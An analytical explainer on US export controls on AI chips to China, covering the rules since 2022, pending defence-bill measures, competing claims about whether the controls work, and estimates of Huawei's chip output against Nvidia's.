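# AI chip export controls on China: judging whether they work and weighing what interested parties say

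## The chip controls and the dispute over them

The AI chip export controls are US rules that forbid, or allow only under licence, the sale to China of advanced AI processors, the memory inside them and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. They also apply to many companies outside the United States, because Washington claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology or software. People disagree about whether the rules slow Chinese AI, and many of the most vocal stand to gain or lose by the answer.

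### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. These multiplications can be done at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units does them far faster than an ordinary computer's main processor. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second.

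One such chip is still far too slow to train a large model. During training, chips process an enormous body of text in batches and, after each batch, adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. An imaginary model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. In practice a chip reaches perhaps 40 per cent of its rated speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate, training would take about 4,750 years on a single H100, or about three months on 20,000 of them wired together.

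Inference means running the finished model to answer users. It takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but the computation is repeated for every question, and models that reason at length before answering produce many tokens. Memory is often a tighter limit than computing speed. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and at one byte each, the example's 500 billion parameters fill 500 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes seven chips. This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor and can supply it with data many times faster than laptop memory can.

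Compute is the total amount of calculation available, which is the number of chips multiplied by what each can do. A company that is short of compute can train a smaller model, train for longer, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. Because it can choose among these, a company that releases one impressive model may still be short of compute.

Several countries share the work of making these chips. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, designs chips but owns no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures its chips, and most of the world's HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC relies on equipment from a handful of suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Nvidia's Chinese counterpart is Huawei, which sells AI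 chips under the name Ascend, and TSMC's is SMIC. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, so SMIC prints its finest circuits with an older type of machine in repeated passes, which costs more and spoils more chips.

### Finished chips, memory and equipment

The controls cover finished chips, chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they take effect at different speeds. A ban on finished chips limits what Chinese companies can buy this year. A ban on chipmaking equipment limits what Chinese factories can produce, but its effect may take years to show because the machines already in China keep working. A ban on HBM falls between the two, since HBM is a component and Chinese chip designers who cannot get enough of it cannot finish their processors, however many processor dies SMIC makes.

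Much confusion comes from using evidence about one of these controls to argue about another. If Huawei sells more AI chips after Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, that is evidence about the ban on finished chips, which removed Huawei's strongest competitor. The controls on memory and equipment limit how many chips Huawei can deliver. A government could, without contradiction, let China buy all the Nvidia chips it wants and block every sale of lithography machines, or do the reverse.

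Supporters of the controls regard the parts as complementary. Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backs tighter rules, Rocco argues in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that if China could use foreign machines to build up its own chip production, this might cancel the benefit of withholding American chips.

The costs of the chip and equipment controls also fall on different companies. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. Nvidia's executives therefore have most at stake in the rules on chips, and ASML's in the rules on equipment.

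### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. The same rule covered equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Nvidia soon released the A800 and then the H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly, so it could sell both to China without a licence.

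BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and instead scored each chip on "total processing performance", which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. A further measure divides the score by the chip's area, so that companies cannot get round the limit by using many small, dense chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It scores about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's score, but it has more memory than the H100 and is capable at inference. Also in 2023, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own limits on exports of chipmaking equipment.

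On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including HBM that South Korean companies make outside the United States. It also extended them to two dozen types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies and other organisations, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries could have bought them up to a cap, and China could not have bought any. One purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

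President Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. His administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip that scores more than three times the 2023 limit, and it published the rule for those sales in January 2026. Most recently, the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule on Chinese developers' renting of restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

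### The bills in Congress

The executive branch made all of these rules and can loosen them as quickly as it tightened them. Congress is now close to writing some of them into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets US military policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so legislators like to attach measures to it that might not get a vote of their own.

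They tried this a year ago with the GAIN AI Act, a bill from the Republican senator Jim Banks. It would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before selling abroad and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, but the final text omitted it after a lobbying campaign that, according to Eastland, Nvidia led and the White House backed.

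Three bills are under consideration this year, and the best known, the AI OVERWATCH Act, deals with finished chips. Two rather different texts have had that name. The House version, which the Republican Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, is mainly about procedure. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, describes it as a process for Congress to oversee chip exports to adversaries. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. Blocking one would be hard, because a president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2.

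According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks's Senate version would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" outright for 18 months. By Eastland's account, in practice this means chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. The bill would still allow exports of less advanced AI chips under individual licences, but the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not, among other things, reduce American supply or enable unauthorised remote use. The supply condition is what remains of the GAIN AI Act.

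The Senate version would thus narrow the H200 route but leave it open. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would affect who can change the policy more than what China can buy now. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says the whole package is meant to stop presidents from bargaining with the controls. The ban's length is uncertain. Eastland gives "at least 18 months", while Lau and colleagues write that an updated draft would make it permanent and extend it to remote access.

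To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or to monitor stocks of them. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that such tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia's location-tracking software, which makes the original objection hard to sustain.

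The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. It would have American officials negotiate with key allies for a period and then direct the administration to impose US controls on foreign suppliers such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier text banned the suppliers' staff from servicing restricted tools already in China, but negotiators have softened it, and Eastland reports that the current text allows servicing with US permission. The change matters a good deal to Chinese factories because these machines need regular maintenance. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* reports that European leaders have urged Washington to drop the measures that affect allied companies.

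As of 5 December 2026, none of the three bills is law, but all three are on course to be included in the final defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version had no comparable chip provisions. Senate leaders put the three bills into theirs, and the two chambers then had to agree on one text. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to include the bills, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last person whose consent the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December. The leaders have not yet released the text, which both chambers must still pass and the president must sign. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at about this stage last year.

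The politics have shifted since then. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that faces allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. US officials suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The episode drew legislators of both parties to the bills, and Mint reports that the White House has signalled support for some of the measures. If the bills fail now, supporters could try again after Democrats take over both chambers in January. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, strongly supporting the chip restrictions.

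### What the two sides claim

Huang has long argued against tighter controls, saying that American companies need to compete in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the licences, saw merit in the related argument that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips is better. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged legislators in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American industry. By contrast, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that American leadership in AI is at risk if competitors like China can get the best chips and equipment. The Chinese government denounces the three bills as a misuse of trade and technology for political ends.

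These positions rest on three claims about what the controls do. The futility claim is that the controls make no important difference to Chinese AI, because developers there can make up the shortfall with smuggled, rented or Chinese-made chips and with more efficient software. The backfire claim is that the controls leave the United States worse off than open sales would, mainly by giving Huawei and its suppliers a protected home market where they can grow and improve their chips. Supporters claim that the controls leave China with much less compute than it would otherwise have, and so help the United States keep its lead in a technology of great economic and military importance.

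## Deciding what would count as success

Two assessments of the controls agree on most of the facts but reach nearly opposite verdicts. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives most weight to AI hardware and concludes that the controls have given the United States a commanding lead there, although Chinese models score about as well as American ones. *Why have US chip export controls failed?*, from the Polish defence news site Defence24, gives most weight to the quality of the models and concludes that the controls have failed, although Chinese chip factories remain years behind TSMC.

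American officials have never settled on one goal either. In a speech three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan (2022), then the national security adviser, dropped the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He did not say how large a lead would be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave narrower reasons for the rule itself: to keep advanced computing from China's military, weapons designers and surveillance agencies, and to limit China's ability to make advanced chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has shown sympathy for a different aim, keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

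### Five goals and their measures

Success at **slowing China's best models** is measured by lag, the number of months between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese one matching it. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an explainer from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with AI risk. Lag is more informative than the difference in scores, which shrinks whenever both countries' models near the top mark on a test. But models improve more in six months when progress is fast, so the gap in ability can grow while the lag stays the same. Chinese labs can also shorten the lag through distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger one's answers.

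**Denying chips to the military.** The measure for this goal is the number of chips that investigators can trace to military laboratories and weapons. That number is a minimum, and it may rise simply because enforcement improves. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the university went on building leading supercomputers with them because shell companies bought them for the military. That experience helps explain why the 2022 rule covers every buyer in China. It also suggests that national totals are a poor measure of this goal, since a weapons laboratory that needs a few thousand chips could probably get them even if Chinese companies were short of millions.

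**Limiting how widely China can serve AI.** How widely China can serve AI depends on its inference capacity, and a shortage would show up as high prices and rationing. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek restricted access for outside developers, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. AI Frontiers also cites press reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle, many in badly run data centres. A count of installed chips can therefore overstate how much AI China can serve.

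**Keeping China dependent on US technology.** Market share is the usual measure of this dependence. Eye on China's newsletter article *Where Are They Now* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from over 95 per cent to under 60. Supporters of chip sales care about this share mainly because of CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers build on and find hard to leave. But sales figures are an imperfect measure of reliance on CUDA, because a Chinese lab that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still writes for CUDA even though no chip has been sold to China.

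**Stopping an independent Chinese chip industry.** The measures of success are how many AI chips China makes and how good they are. Commentators often cite self-sufficiency instead, meaning the share of China's AI chips that come from Chinese companies. Eye on China puts it at 41 per cent in 2025, up from less than 10 per cent in 2020. But that share can rise without any growth in output. Suppose China makes 200,000 chips and imports 800,000, so it is 20 per cent self-sufficient. If a ban cuts imports to 300,000, the share doubles to 40 per cent even though China still makes 200,000 chips.

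### Where the goals conflict

No policy can do well on all five measures. Letting Nvidia sell chips in China helps preserve its market share, since Huawei may get any sales that Washington blocks, but every chip sold also adds to Chinese labs' compute.

Critics raised this problem in September 2022, when word of the chip ban came out a month before the full rule. They argued that the lost revenue would go to Chinese chip designers, who had lacked customers. CSIS replied that the October rule dealt with this danger by also cutting off chipmaking equipment, so Chinese companies would gain customers but be unable to supply them. ITIF (2025), another Washington think tank, would keep the equipment controls but opposes broad restrictions on chips because it thinks they hasten China's rise. Its preferred mix would keep China dependent on American chips and hold back Chinese factories, but it would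 also give Chinese labs more compute in the meantime.

Remote access, which let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries' data centres, was a compromise between the same goals. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, defends it as a deliberate trade-off that drew Chinese business away from Chinese chipmakers and kept the hardware in friendly countries. But allowing remote access doesn't help slow Chinese models, because a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one.

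Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by a research firm that specialises in China, estimates how much compute the United States would have relative to what Chinese companies can use under two policies. If Washington steers Chinese customers towards renting from the large American cloud companies, the United States would have 7 times as much in 2027. By 2030 the ratio would fall to 5 if China struggles to expand its chip production and to 3 if it succeeds. If Washington instead closes off renting, smuggling and H200 sales, the ratio would be 12 in 2027. In 2030 it would be 17 if China struggles to expand production and 5 if it succeeds.

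These estimates allow a rough test of the backfire claim. Suppose strict controls themselves turn a weak Chinese expansion into a strong one. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under either policy, but the United States has a larger lead until then under strict controls. Someone who cares most about the compute gap before 2030 should still prefer strict controls, though someone who cares about Nvidia's sales, or about competition from Huawei in the 2030s, might not.

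### What would have happened without the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without them. Because nobody can observe the counterfactual, the observed lag of six and a half months fits the supporters' claim, the futility claim and the backfire claim. If Chinese models would have trailed by two months without the controls, the controls have added four and a half months to the lag. If they would have trailed by six and a half anyway, the controls have added nothing. If they would have trailed by eight, the controls have shortened the US lead by a month and a half, by pushing Chinese engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently.

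The controls should be judged against what China would have achieved without them, so its progress after 2022 does not show that they failed. SMIC has learned to make better chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. But AI Frontiers argues that with Dutch permission it would have received its first machine in 2019 and bought many more, and would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. SMIC's actual progress is slow by comparison. The market for older kinds of chip gives this argument some support, because China could freely buy the equipment to make them and expanded so much that Western companies cut back their investment.

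Defence24 cites the growth of Chinese state funding as evidence that the controls set off a mobilisation. But its figures begin with a $22 billion fund in 2014, eight years before the first chip rules, so at least part of the effort would have happened anyway.

Nor does "China is behind" show that the controls succeeded. American companies led before 2022 and have far more money to spend on chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, by 80,000 Hours' account, and they might well trail even if they could buy whatever they could afford. (A shortage of chips may itself be one reason they earn so little, which makes the two causes hard to separate.)

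A sudden change in the rules offers better evidence, because other things have less time to change. The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad look like such a test. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), a Shanghai investor described the short-term effect of these limits, together with new efforts by American companies to prevent distillation, as a "total lockdown". If Chinese labs release weaker models this winter, either measure could be the reason. Comparing labs that relied on rented chips with labs that had their own would help, since distillation limits should hurt both groups.

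### How soon very powerful AI arrives

A delay is worth more if something important happens during it. Suppose the controls set China back by eighteen months and its own chip industry makes up the loss by 2033. The delay would matter a lot if AI systems that could transform military and economic power arrived in 2029, while China was still behind. If they arrived in 2045, China would have caught up long before, and the only lasting effect of the controls would be the lost sales.

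*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) divides the dispute into three questions: whether AI will progress to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans, or level off for a long time; whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs; and whether China is racing for the lead. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as Washington can enforce them. If progress levels off and copying is easy, they think the controls offer less and might hinder the spread of American systems abroad.

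The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) held that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains and that the leading models had become hard to tell apart. It argued that, with no decisive breakthrough in sight, delaying China by a few years would achieve little, while the controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

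The plateau did not come. During 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, whose abilities raised serious national security concerns, and the US government restricted foreign access to two of the company's later models because of their hacking skills, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes. By the end of November AI was also solving long-standing mathematical problems. A plateau was the main condition of the commentary's argument, so that argument no longer supports loosening the controls. Its other points, about lost sales and the capable models that Chinese labs build anyway, do not depend on a plateau.

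People who expect fast AI progress measure a lead in weeks. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. He runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, and he wants tighter controls partly to give American companies room to slow down for safety. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he has asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. A wait that long would use up roughly 30 to 45 per cent of a lead of six and a half months if Chinese labs kept going.

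Rhodium Group identifies the central disagreement as whether AI that builds its own successors would give the first country to have it a decisive lead, or whether the effects would spread out over years. The rapid progress of 2026 does not settle this. If the decisive systems come early, the controls may also take effect too late. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argued that China could gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and that the controls would constrain it only once a single model needed millions.

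### What would count against each claim

A claim about the controls can be tested only if it specifies how large an effect to expect and by when. Much of the debate leaves out both. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls "alone" will largely fail to slow Chinese AI or win the United States time, but Sullivan's 2022 strategy already paired them with investment at home. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, finds that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting leadership. This contradicts supporters who promised lasting leadership but is consistent with a promise of a two-year delay.

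Other versions can't be refuted because the people who hold them count opposite results as confirmation. Some supporters treat a weak Chinese model as proof that the controls work and a strong one as proof that they need tightening. Some critics say the controls caused every Chinese advance and call every Chinese shortage temporary. For each claim, the table lists observations that would make it less likely, though no single observation would settle it.

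| Claim | What would count against it | Version that no observation could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters: the controls leave China with much less compute and help the United States keep its lead | Chinese labs' total compute, including smuggled and rented chips, grows as fast as American labs' for several years; or Chinese labs gain free access to foreign chips and their models improve no faster | "If China falls behind, the controls work; if it catches up, they were too loose" |
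| Futility: the controls make no important difference | Labs that lose access to foreign chips delay models or ration users, while labs with their own chips do not; or Chinese buyers keep paying far above the normal price for restricted chips | "China will get there in the end", with no date |
| Backfire: the controls leave the United States worse off than open sales would, mainly by building up Huawei and its suppliers | Chinese chip output stays well below home demand despite the protected market; or Beijing keeps American chips out even when Washington allows their sale, and funds Chinese ones regardless | "Every Chinese advance is due to the controls, and every shortage is temporary" |

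## Estimating how many AI chips China can make

Both the supporters' claim and the backfire claim depend on how much compute China's own factories can produce. A year's output is the number of working chips multiplied by the performance of each. Huawei publishes the performance of its chips but not how many it makes, so analysts estimate that number from the supply of parts.

An AI chip needs one or more dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, which joins the dies and the memory on a base of very fine wiring. The scarcest input limits how many chips can be made. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, takes two dies and eight stacks of HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that Chinese factories would have enough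 dies in 2026 for more than five million 910Cs. But it forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, would produce only about two million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 chips.

### Yield and the cost of a good chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly at random across a silicon wafer, and one can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area in square millimetres, the yield is about e^(−D × A).

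Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives an example in which 70 per cent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same formula gives a yield of 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and 35 per cent for those of the newer Ascend 950, which Huawei shrank to about 400. A wafer of the smaller dies would therefore contain about twice as much working silicon, though each finished chip has less of it.

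Estimates of SMIC's yields vary. The bank Mizuho put them at about 30 per cent, according to Wccftech (2025). *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of less than 50 per cent, against 90 per cent at TSMC. At the same price per wafer, a factory with a 30 per cent yield pays three times as much for each good die as one with a 90 per cent yield.

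SMIC's wafers also cost more to process, because without extreme ultraviolet machines it needs several passes to print the finest patterns. Its best process still fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. So Huawei needs roughly twice the silicon for the same circuitry, and more of it is faulty. State subsidies can cover the extra cost but can't replace a missing part.

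### McGuire's estimate

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) compared Huawei's output of compute with Nvidia's. McGuire works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and wrote the analysis to oppose the H200 sales that the Trump administration had just approved.

The median case assumes that Huawei made 400,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, at the high end of the public estimates McGuire used. The high case assumes 800,000, rising to two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. For Nvidia, McGuire assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025, in line with a statement by Jensen Huang, and growth of 50 per cent a year.

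In the high case, Huawei produced about 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, and the figure falls to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output grows fivefold, but Nvidia's grows more because it also makes more chips and each new generation is much faster. In the median case, the figure starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent.

The sum for 2025 is easy to redo with the performance figures that Blablová and Rahman list for 16-bit arithmetic. A 910C performs 752 trillion operations a second, Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion, and its B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, performs 2,250 trillion. McGuire cites reporting that 80 per cent of Nvidia's chips that year were Blackwells and the rest came from the H100's generation. The high case then works out as follows:

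- Huawei: 800,000 × 752 trillion = 6.0 × 10^20 operations a second
- Nvidia: (3.6 million × 2,250 trillion) + (0.9 million × 989 trillion) = 9.0 × 10^21 operations a second

Huawei's total is 6.7 per cent of Nvidia's, somewhat more than McGuire's 5 per cent. The difference probably comes from how each method scores the Blackwell chips. The B200 is three times as fast as the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, but the best American chip is about five times as powerful by McGuire's measure. If every Blackwell counts as five 910Cs, Huawei's share is 4.2 per cent, so McGuire's figure is reasonable.

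The number of Huawei chips is much less certain than their speed, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Huawei's share is 1.7 per cent with 200,000 chips and only about 13 per cent with 1.6 million.

The ratio compares only Huawei and Nvidia, though, and other companies in both countries make AI chips. McGuire estimates that Google's chips added about 34 per cent to Nvidia's compute in 2025, while 300,000 chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon would have added 12 per cent to Huawei's. Including both lowers the ratio from 5 per cent to about 4. Even 4 per cent may be too high, because Cambricon shipped only about 142,000 chips that year, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

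### Why the counts for 2025 disagree

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that China could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Zafar, 2025, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Three months later Patel and colleagues put the figure at 805,000 and said 200,000 was far too low. Mizuho expected more than 700,000, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000.

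Much of the gap may arise because Kessler was talking about what China could produce, whereas the larger figures include every chip that Huawei finished, even those with foreign parts. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in breach of the controls, some through Sophgo, a Chinese company that posed as the customer. The memory came mostly from Samsung. Washington announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until the end of the month to comply, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that time. In all, China had acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

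The 800,000 chips of 2025 are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make, because they mainly reflect Huawei stocking up before new rules took effect and evading those already in force. Kessler's 200,000 is a production figure, so the fourfold difference doesn't show that China beat the controls by that much.

Some of the confusion comes simply from mixing up dies with chips, or one year with another. A 910C contains two dies, so a report of 1.6 million dies may mean 800,000 chips. McGuire gives 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips as SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025, but Patel and colleagues' similar figure is for 2026 and assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

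### Testing the forecasts against 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. It based this figure on which memory each type of chip could use. The table converts Epoch AI's counts into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. A 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.76.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100 equivalents |
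|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is about 870,000 H100 equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. About two-fifths of Huawei's compute still depends on foreign HBM.

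This is still an estimate. Epoch AI points out that the Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million as the number Huawei expected to ship, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's own reported target for the 950PR. The 950DT figures are the most doubtful, since that chip was due only in the last quarter of the year. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* (2026), a weak source from a Russian news site, reports that large systems built from the 950DT are still in testing and that bulk deliveries may be delayed until 2027. If all 320,000 of these chips were delayed, Huawei's output would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

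Huawei's own claims are consistent with high production. The company says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, together they contain more than 384,000.

Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) described a plan, citing people familiar with it. The table compares that plan and other earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates.

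| Forecast | Current estimate | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler: at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000, many with foreign parts | Not for Huawei's total; perhaps for wholly Chinese chips |
| McGuire: one to two million chips in 2026, with at most about 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute | 1.5 million, with just under 4 per cent | Yes |
| Patel and colleagues: Chinese HBM will be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 | 240,000 | Roughly |
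| Patel and colleagues: without smuggling, Huawei will make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 | About 1.27 million without the smuggled HBM | No |
| Bloomberg: Huawei will make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 | 430,000 | No, though it made more chips of other kinds |

Patel and colleagues were about right on Chinese HBM but wrong on the total number of chips, because Huawei found a way to sell chips without HBM. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT and handles the first stage of inference, when it reads the user's prompt. That stage takes many calculations for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory matters less. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei's memory stockpile also lasted longer than they expected.

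A lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, has held up less well. It put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Epoch AI's total is equivalent to about 350,000 B300s, measured by speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) used the Institute's estimate to argue for tighter controls.

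### Prices and Chinese memory

In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Cambricon and two smaller companies had raised their prices by similar amounts. People familiar with the prices blamed the shortage of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market at several times the price abroad.

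HBM can't be the whole explanation. The price of the 950PR also rose by about a third over the year, from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and that chip probably contains no true HBM. Huawei calls its memory HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the memory's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that it is closer to phone memory. Demand was rising too. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) linked a 20 per cent rise in the 950PR's price to orders that followed the release of DeepSeek's V4 model. The price rises show that chips are scarce, but they don't by themselves show which part is limiting production.

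CXMT's behaviour is better evidence that memory is the bottleneck. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that in October 2026 CXMT was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its output worked. SK Hynix's yield is about 70 per cent, so CXMT has to produce roughly two to three and a half times as much as SK Hynix for every usable stack. It is going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere.

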